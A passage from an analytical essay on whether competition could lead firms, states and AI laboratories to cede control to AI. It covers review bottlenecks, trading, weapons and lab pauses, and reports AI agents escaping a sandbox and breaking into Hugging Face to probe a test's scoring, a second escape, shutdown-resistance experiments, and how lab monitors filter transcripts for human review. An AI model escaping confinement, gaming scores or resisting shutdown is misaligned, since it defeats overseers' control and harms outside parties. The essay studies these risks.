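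output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. Doubling both inputs raises it to 2. The equal weights are invented for the example. The paper applies the idea to several stages in a row.

As long as people have to do the checking, a firm can't pull far ahead by having AI write more code, so a rival that delegates less isn't in much danger. But by the same formula, a firm would gain a lot if it could automate the checking too, and its incentive to do so grows as code gets cheaper.

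In June 2025 the technology chief of a business software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, which he measured by the number of *pull requests* per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of these pull requests, made by 802 developers.

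| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The company hit its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same months, is a gain of 46%, but two stricter methods gave much smaller gains. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending and had many new projects. In code that predated 2022, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance.

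The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers rose by half. For every 100 changes it had made before, it now made 310. People reviewed about 211 of these, more than twice the earlier figure of about 89, but the number that no person looked at rose from about 11 to about 99. This rise was mostly a result of the higher volume, although late in the period the company also began to let AI approve some changes automatically.

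He and colleagues estimate that, as AI use grew, each developer undid 1.4 times as many earlier changes but made 1.8 times as many changes overall, so the share of work spent on undoing mistakes didn't rise. In the model with costly errors, this suggests that *b* is low. He and colleagues are more cautious, because such counts miss slow damage, like code that nobody at the company understands any more.

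### Using AI and letting it decide

Nearly all of these figures measure whether firms use AI, not how much they rely on it. The Census data count a firm as an AI user whether its staff rewrite letters drafted by a chatbot or it lets software set its prices. The argument that selection could lead to AI control depends on firms of the second kind outcompeting firms of the first, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

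Delegation can also grow without anyone deciding to delegate. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, people still approved about half of all changes without commenting, and someone who approves code without reading it has effectively delegated the decision. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person with AI help were closed without explicit review, and that those from contributors with little stake in the code received less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review among 224 organisations as signs of automation increased.

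McKinsey's high performers are the nearest thing to a direct comparison. In most business functions, they were more than three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling up agents. They were also more likely to have defined how and when a person must check AI output. This fits the model where errors are expensive and the best level of delegation is somewhere in the middle. But the group had only 92 members, who qualified by crediting AI with their success, so the comparison can't show that checking caused the profits. A company with rules about human checks may also apply them to fewer decisions as it grows.

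### Trading too fast for people

Speed did push people out of the decisions in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, examined two investments that both follow the S&P 500 share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moves before the other, a quick enough trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk. Such an opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011.

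People take about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so they were already too slow in 2005. After that, the contest was between machines, and one company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. Competition kept raising the speed a firm needed to win, much as in Alchian's race for the relatively fastest, but the typical profit from each opportunity hardly changed over those years.

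Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the race directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records for 43 days in 2015, which include the failed attempts to trade that ordinary data leave out. For a typical large company's shares, there was about one race a minute, usually decided within 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated that the race costs investors in the world's stock markets around $5 billion a year.

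The early premises hold here. Trading firms differed in how fast they could act without people, the faster ones won, and a handful ended up with most of the business. Yet the owners still collect the profits, choose the strategies and have the power to switch the programs off. Exchanges can stop trading when prices fall too fast, and American regulators extended such pauses to individual shares after the 2010 crash. People no longer decide each trade, but they still decide what kinds of trading to allow, so this falls well short of AI control.

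On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, sent a flood of unintended orders that lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Outside investors had to rescue Knight within days, and it merged with a rival the following year. Competition quickly removed a careless firm, but no firm responded by hiring people to approve each trade.

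Budish and his colleagues proposed collecting orders and settling them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that traders would compete on price instead of speed. This would be a rough version of the competition test. It would end the race for speed, but I doubt anyone expects it to bring back human traders, since programs are cheaper as well as faster. Taiwan's stock exchange settled orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading to be more like other large exchanges.

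### States that rarely die

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. He argued that because no authority protects states from each other, those that look after themselves badly will suffer, and the rest will learn from their example. He expected rival states to become more alike as they copied the weapons and methods of the most capable.

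Waltz knew that selection by elimination was the weak part of the comparison between states and firms. He noted that few states die and many firms do, and said he would rather bet on Uganda being around in a hundred years than on Ford or IBM.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) examines the deaths of states. About half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, so conquest was once a serious risk. *Buffer states*, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die, and whether a state is a buffer depends more on geography than on how well it is run. Conquest has become rare since 1945, which Fazal attributes to a norm against it that the United States did much to establish and enforce. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months.

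A state that kept people in charge of its ministries and army would therefore be unlikely to disappear because of that choice. This weakens the claim by MacInnes and colleagues that whatever is effective becomes mandatory, because much of the evidence for harsh selection among states comes from centuries when losing a war could end a state. The norm could weaken, though, and small countries next to heavily automated ones would then be in the most danger.

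States can copy their rivals even when no state is eliminated. After its defeat by Prussia in 1871, France adopted conscription and a general staff much like Prussia's. A state can also lose trade, territory or influence for decades without disappearing, and its leaders may automate to prevent that, for reasons similar to those of the board that automates because it fears its rivals will. Waltz's theory therefore gives some support to the third premise for states, mostly through imitation, the second half of the theory.

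### Weapons and military decisions

Militaries have for decades let machines decide to fire when people would be too slow. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without waiting for a sailor, who would have only seconds to act. Trading firms automate for much the same reason, but mistakes with weapons kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A review for the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been taught to trust the software. They also had less time to decide than Petrov, who distrusted his warning system.

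The war in Ukraine has added a different reason to delegate to AI. Both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones, and a drone that can finish its flight alone doesn't need the link. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is a field estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, but if it is even roughly right, the gain from this kind of delegation is far larger than any in the data on firms, and an enemy can see it work and copy it within months.

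In most of these cases a person still chooses the target and the software handles the final stage. It is harder to tell what people decide when software also proposes the targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts check every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, people formally approved the strikes but did very little to check the targets.

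The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Commanders can decide how much judgment is appropriate, and a commander under attack has good reasons to accept less of it.

Governments have been firmer about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, then the presidents of the United States and China, affirmed that people and not AI should control the decision to use them. Countries give up relatively little by keeping that promise if their submarines can strike back after an attack. They gain little from launching a few minutes sooner, and launching on a false alarm could lead to their own destruction. The promise covers the launch order but not the software that detects an attack and advises a president who has minutes to respond.

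## The AI laboratories as a test of both explanations

Whichever explanation is right, the companies that build the most capable AI systems are likely to be among the first to lose control to them. They can use a new model months before their customers, they give their models much of their own work, and they compete hard for customers, staff and investors. A system that sought power could also gain more there than in a freight company, because the models write code for the computers that will train their successors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published the most about what happens inside their companies.

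### How much work the companies hand over

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an early version of it.

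The share of code that Claude wrote doesn't show who decided what the code should do. An engineer who asks for a faster search page has delegated the coding and perhaps the design, but not the choice of project. Anthropic came closer to measuring delegated decisions with its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The index grades research and engineering work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, called "leads", Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5.

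In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the figure as one that spends all night on a successful one.

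In all these cases, the companies measured themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic drew its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and that it admits limits including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. OpenAI also used an AI agent to decide whether its agents had succeeded. In May, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of the company's own staff. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

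METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that people still controlled the research. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Either their estimate was far too high or bottlenecks elsewhere in the process kept most of the gain from speeding up progress.

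This is the best evidence yet that an institution can do better by delegating more, because AI companies compete on how good their models are. But it covers only one company, measured on tasks with clear answers. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), published by the minor outlet Bot Mutiny, reports that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic might have pulled ahead of the others, but METR also suggested more ordinary explanations, such as earlier scores that understated how good Anthropic's models were.

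Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the material commercially sensitive and said that publishing it could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The second reason may be good, but both concern competitors, so competition has already made it harder for the public to see what is going on.

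### Who checks the agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. Further automated review reduces these to about 50, which go to people. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so about one in every one to two million reaches a person through this process.

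That might be enough if the software picks the right 50. But people then depend on automated systems to select the behaviour they examine, and if those systems missed a new kind of misbehaviour, perhaps nobody would look for it.

Code review is under the same strain. Anthropic says people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. The company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. That is a reason to add the reviewer but a poor reason to remove people, since it would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs.

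People still make the larger decisions. OpenAI says its researchers set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the second copy preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude could often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but a company that let it overrule its researchers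 in general would have made worse decisions.

So the laboratories have not stopped depending on human thought, which selection-driven control would require.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts. The company dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

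Anthropic's main stated reason was competition, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it would fall behind, which it thinks would itself be bad for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member gave a different reason, that a rule with a single trigger restricted the company when it needed more flexible responses. A company with no rivals could also have found the rule too rigid.

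Critch's boards stop meeting with the automated chief executive for much the same reason that Anthropic's executive gave. But Anthropic had not lost its customers to a less careful company, as Birch did. It acted because it expected to fall behind, so the cause was fear of rivals rather than selection between firms. Anthropic also gave up less than Critch's boards did. According to GovAI, it did not lower any existing safeguard, and it began to publish regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same, which would make competition raise safety instead of lowering it.

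The company still has to judge for itself when it has reached a dangerous level. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human help.) In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential version put the best estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. A company that would be worse off for crossing a threshold has a reason to interpret its own estimates as falling below it, even if everyone involved is honest.

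By the summer, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. *When AI builds itself* argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. This fairly describes why people might fail to agree to stop, though Anthropic benefits if the public thinks the company has no choice.

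### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

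This supports part of Carlsmith's argument, because the agents broke into another company's computers to find out what would score well on a task that had nothing to do with that company. Hundreds of them also coordinated without permission, which he thought was one way a system might gain power.

The incident does not fit the rest of the seizure explanation. METR's findings do not suggest that the agents wanted lasting authority over anyone, and they would have had little use for it once they understood the scoring. Their access to one company's files served a single purpose, unlike money, which can serve many. OpenAI could also shut down the service its agents ran on, and did so the day it discovered what had happened.

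It had less success in preventing a second escape. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and reached a public chatbot, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither incident shows that an AI system is planning to take over a company, but they do show that a laboratory can fail to confine its own models twice in about ten weeks. That is worrying if a later model has a worse reason for getting out.

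### The pauses

Competition does not always force companies to carry on, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their work. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Its frontier training now has no internet access, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

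OpenAI's data show how much one of these restrictions slowed it down. On 7 August, the company found early signs that its newest model, Astra, could be dangerous in the hands of hackers, so it limited work on Astra to more secure systems. The next week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other projects onto the spare machines, and computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall.

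Those percentages imply that for every 100 units of computing power used before the restriction, about 25 went to Astra-class models and 75 to others, compared with about 10 and 87 afterwards. The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally shift to other uses whenever a company restricts one. Restricting the most dangerous model can still be worthwhile, but it is not much of a pause.

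On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but courts cannot enforce it.

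The accord evidently didn't satisfy the people who had asked for a slowdown. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, arguing that only a law could make every company comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He also announced that Anthropic had put off *pretraining* its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment.

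The company also began to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The wait affects delegation directly, because it gives people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next. Anthropic had said in February that promising such measures alone made no sense, but in November it took some of them alone. It could do so without falling behind if it was ahead, and METR's findings suggest that it was at least moving fast. Waiting by choice is also less risky than promising to wait, because the company can stop as soon as a rival gets too close.

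### Whether pausing cost them anything

OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology magazine InfoCom. The company also says it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It did not quantify the disadvantage, and an 11-day pause is probably too short to show up in sales.

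Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". He explained that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, six weeks of lost progress equals about twelve weeks at the old rate. The true loss should be smaller because the company continued smaller experiments, though it was also moving more than 100 people to safety work.

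Investors did not seem worried. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price change is weak evidence, especially for a company that had joined the stock market only 11 days before, and other news could have caused it. Still, a simple theory of ruthless competition implies that the shares should have fallen.

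Customers might also reward caution, as airline passengers do, if they worry that a supplier's agents could attack them. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had broken out, which gave the company commercial reasons to look careful. If OpenAI paused for those reasons, the pauses were a result of competition rather than an exception to it.

Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemic against Amodei's proposals, so it deserves some caution. Even if it is accurate, Google might have released the same models on the same dates if nobody else had paused.

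This evidence doesn't settle whether the companies that paused fell behind. METR's measurements ended in October, before Anthropic announced its delay. Better evidence would be how Anthropic's next model compares with its rivals at release, and how many customers the company has lost by then. Even if one careful company fell behind, that would prove little, because companies fall behind for many reasons, but the next board considering a pause would find it hard to ignore.

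### The two tests applied to the laboratories

AI systems did not gain control of either company in these episodes, so the two tests are limited to whether each episode would have happened anyway. The middle column shows the replacement test, and the last shows the competition test.

| Episode | With harmless systems | Without competition |
|---|---|---|
| The companies hand coding and research to AI | Yes | Probably, but more slowly |
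| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Yes | Probably not, if its main reason is the real one |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Depends on what counts as a tendency to gain power | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training | Only if the agents still broke out | Yes, and perhaps for longer |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Perhaps, to protect it from theft | Probably |

Delegation is the biggest of the five changes, and neither explanation seems necessary for it. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who had not written any code for about five months. A laboratory without rivals would still want tools that do weeks of tedious work in an afternoon. Competition probably made the companies adopt these tools faster and will make them harder to give up, but the first steps toward delegation look more like those of Alder's bored owners.

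The answers about Hugging Face are uncertain for two reasons. First, if METR is right about the motive, a system with no interest in power might have attacked to find out how the scoring worked. Replacing the agents would have prevented the attack only if the new ones also respected the limits of their task. Second, a company under less pressure might have built a better barrier around its agents, or it might still have made the same mistake. The material OpenAI and METR have published doesn't show whether haste caused the weakness.

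On the same day as Amodei's second essay, according to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies could adjust as safety research improved. If they are right, Christiano's faithful systems would not be enough to keep owners in charge, because the owners could no longer tell what they were approving.

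Some people inside the laboratories may not want to stay in charge. According to Lotz, a view has spread among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it, though others hotly dispute this. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If the people who run a laboratory came to share the employees' view, they could give up control even if no AI system schemed to take it and no rival forced them to.

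## Whether control gained through competition counts as power-seeking

If a laboratory's staff gave their models authority because they thought it right, the models would gain power without having sought it. Competition could have the same effect across a whole economy. This suggests an argument that nothing in selection-driven control seeks power. Seeking power means choosing actions because they gain or keep power, and nothing in selection-driven control chooses actions for that reason.

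The definition of seeking suits people well, and Carlsmith uses a similar one for AI that excludes power a system gains without trying. But the claim about selection-driven control is false as stated. The companies in the production web seek customers, money and factories, which are all forms of power, and their boards automate to get more of them. The argument supports only the narrower claim that no board automates in order to give power to AI systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch quotes a summary of this kind of bargain by the research group AI Impacts, "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future", in which Bob seeks power but AI ends up with it.

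Some AI systems in Critch's stories also seek power deliberately. In his fastest version, a company releases free software that can bargain by email, and people use it to set up automated organisations that broker deals for a cut of the profits. Within months, some of these organisations run anonymous news sites and leak true information about companies to make them more willing to do business. Homeowners get free cars and yachts to deter them from supporting regulation. Armed drones visit heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Critch uses the story to illustrate a process in which it hardly matters who does what. He claims only that no single source of agency causes the disaster, so dozens of systems could seek power without contradicting him.

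The definition may also be too narrow. People say that roots seek water and that a missile seeks heat, though neither chooses anything. Philosophers have proposed looser standards for having a goal. Whether control gained through competition counts as power-seeking depends on which standard one accepts, and on whether one is asking about an AI system, an institution or the competitive process itself.

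### Four standards for seeking

*Planning* makes the definition above more exact. By this standard, something seeks power if it predicts how much power each possible action would bring and chooses partly on that basis. Alder's scheming system asked for access to the payments account. Suppose the owners had offered it a card that could only buy fuel. A system that just needed to pay for fuel would have accepted the card, while one seeking power would have found a reason to refuse it.

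*Function* requires no planning. In "Functions" (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright explained why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, although it does both. Hearts exist because they pump blood, and they would still exist if they beat silently. By the function standard, something seeks power if it has a trait because that trait gains it power.

Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's account with the example of a leaking gas hose. The escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend the hose, so the leak stays. The leak is there because it releases gas, but nobody would say that releasing gas is its function. On Ruth Millikan's account, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), a trait has a function only if it descends from earlier copies and exists partly because of what they did. The leak therefore has no function, because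 it was not copied from an earlier leak.

The dispatch program with the odd file format is much like the leak. It survives because the format makes it hard to replace, but no company copied it for that reason. If developers started each new program by copying whichever old ones were still running, the format would acquire a function in Millikan's sense.

The *as-if* standard comes from Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that something has a goal if others can reliably predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. This could easily include too much. Dennett joked that one could credit a lectern with a strong desire to stay exactly where it is. That supposition predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but adds nothing to what people already know about lecterns. The standard should therefore be that something seeks power in this sense if supposing that it wants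 power predicts its behaviour better than an equally simple alternative does, especially in situations where the two predictions differ.

The shutdown experiments show how such a comparison works. A model might have kept running its script after a shutdown warning because it wanted to survive, or because it was confused about which instruction mattered more. A confused model should stop resisting once the prompt tells it to allow the shutdown even if that keeps it from finishing its tasks, while a model that wants to survive might still resist. Three leading models stopped resisting when given this instruction, which favours confusion as the explanation.

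Samir Okasha added a condition for evolved things in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He argued that biologists can justifiably speak of an animal's goal only when its evolved traits all contribute to one end, as a hawk's eyes, wings and talons do, rather than work against each other.

*Recovery* means reaching the same result after interference. In 1890, William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo climbs the wall. By the recovery standard, something seeks power if it still ends up with power when people block its route in any of a wide range of ways. Critch doesn't recommend treating processes as agents, but he offers a similar test to readers who insist on it. They could count a process as an agent if it extends across several agents and tends to keep going when someone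 interferes with one of them. A river would pass a test of recovery alone, since water finds another way to the sea when someone dams a channel.

### AI systems

Alder's scheming system counts as power-seeking under the planning, as-if and recovery standards. It meets the recovery standard because it would try something else if the owners refused it the payments account. It may not meet the function standard, because its aim arose by accident in training and it doesn't descend from earlier systems that prospered because they had the same aim. Since the most dangerous system in the example may not count as power-seeking under the function standard, that standard can't replace the planning standard, though it may be useful alongside it.

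Alder's truthful system fails on all four. It never did anything to gain authority, it would hand it back on request, and assuming it does what its owners ask predicts its behaviour better than assuming it wants power. If the owners brought back a manager, customers might leave until the owners returned authority to the system, but then the customers and owners would have restored it, not the system.

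A pricing program that companies copy because it wins orders is harder to judge. Suppose a supplier sells two versions that set identical prices, but one also requests permission during installation to sign contracts, because a programmer thought this would save customers time. If each copy in use this year leads to 1.2 copies next year, whichever version it is, the request has no function, even if most companies happen to have the version that makes it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this point with a toy in which balls fall through smaller and smaller holes. All the balls that reach the bottom are green, but only because the smallest balls happen to be green.

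If signing its own contracts wins the program more orders, each copy of the version that asks for this authority might become 1.3 copies a year later, and each copy of the other version 1.1. The version that asks would then grow from 10% of copies to 50% in about 13 years. The request would by then be common because it gains the program authority, so the program would be seeking power by the function standard. It would still not meet the planning standard. It would not meet the recovery standard either, because the program would not ask a customer again after they clicked "no".

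The lancet liver fluke, which makes an ant climb a blade of grass, also has this kind of function without a plan. It controls the ant because earlier flukes that did so got into grazing animals. The fluke that steers the ant from inside its head doesn't even benefit, because it never reproduces and only its companions in the abdomen infect the next host. Controlling an ant also helps the flukes with only one thing, so it is hardly power in the sense of being able to bring about many different outcomes. Infected ants climb when the air is cool, so a farmer who knows this can keep sheep out of the field at those times, and the fluke can't think of another plan.

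Hendrycks uses the fluke to support the claim that evolution could make AI systems behave as though they meant to spread, even if they had no such intention. In the same paper he also predicts that power-seeking systems will purposely manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom, but the fluke is evidence only for the first claim. Selection might eventually produce systems that plan, since planning is useful and evolution did produce animals that plan. Until then, people could deal with an evolved trait much as the farmer deals with the fluke, by changing the conditions the trait depends on, because a system without a plan cannot counter the change.

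### Institutions

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can itself be an agent, so saying that Alder wants a larger market share could mean more than that its directors want one. They count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has some motivation about how things should be, and can act on the two together. A small robot that rolls around a table and stands fallen cylinders upright would qualify. A committee can too, if its procedures give it reasonably consistent views and it acts on them.

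A group's views can also differ from those of most of its members. Suppose Alder's three directors vote on whether to let AI set prices and on the two reasons for doing so.

| | Would it raise market share? | Should Alder do whatever raises market share? | Should Alder do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

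Each director's views are consistent, but most directors accept each reason, and most reject the conclusion. A company can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the reasons and doing whatever follows from them. Alder would then let AI set its prices even though two of its three directors oppose this.

A company that votes for market share in this way seeks power by the planning standard, for itself rather than for its software. It usually meets the as-if and recovery standards too, because it looks for another way to grow when one fails. It may meet the function standard if its habits have survived because they brought in money. Okasha's condition can still rule out companies whose departments work against each other, such as one whose sales team promises deliveries the lorry depot can't make.

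As AI takes over the company's decisions, it becomes harder to distinguish the company's power from its software's power. In Carlsmith's example, three programs replace a company's chief executive. One generates plans, one predicts their earnings, and one predicts how humans would judge them. Suppose the first proposes a campaign against a law requiring human approval of prices, the second ranks that plan highest, and the third predicts approval. The company has then chosen the campaign because it preserves the company's power, although none of the three programs wanted anything.

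This is the best case for saying that competition can lead to power-seeking AI. An institution made of AI systems would be seeking power, and inspecting the systems one at a time would not reveal it. As Christiano would point out, the owners could still give the company a different aim, but only while they could overrule it. In Critch's stories the directors eventually can't overrule it, and from then on "the company seeks power" and "an AI system seeks power" describe nearly the same thing.

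### The competitive process

Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. His answer is "Moloch", the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, which he uses as a figure of speech. Critch notes that Alexander doesn't point to any particular agent in the system.

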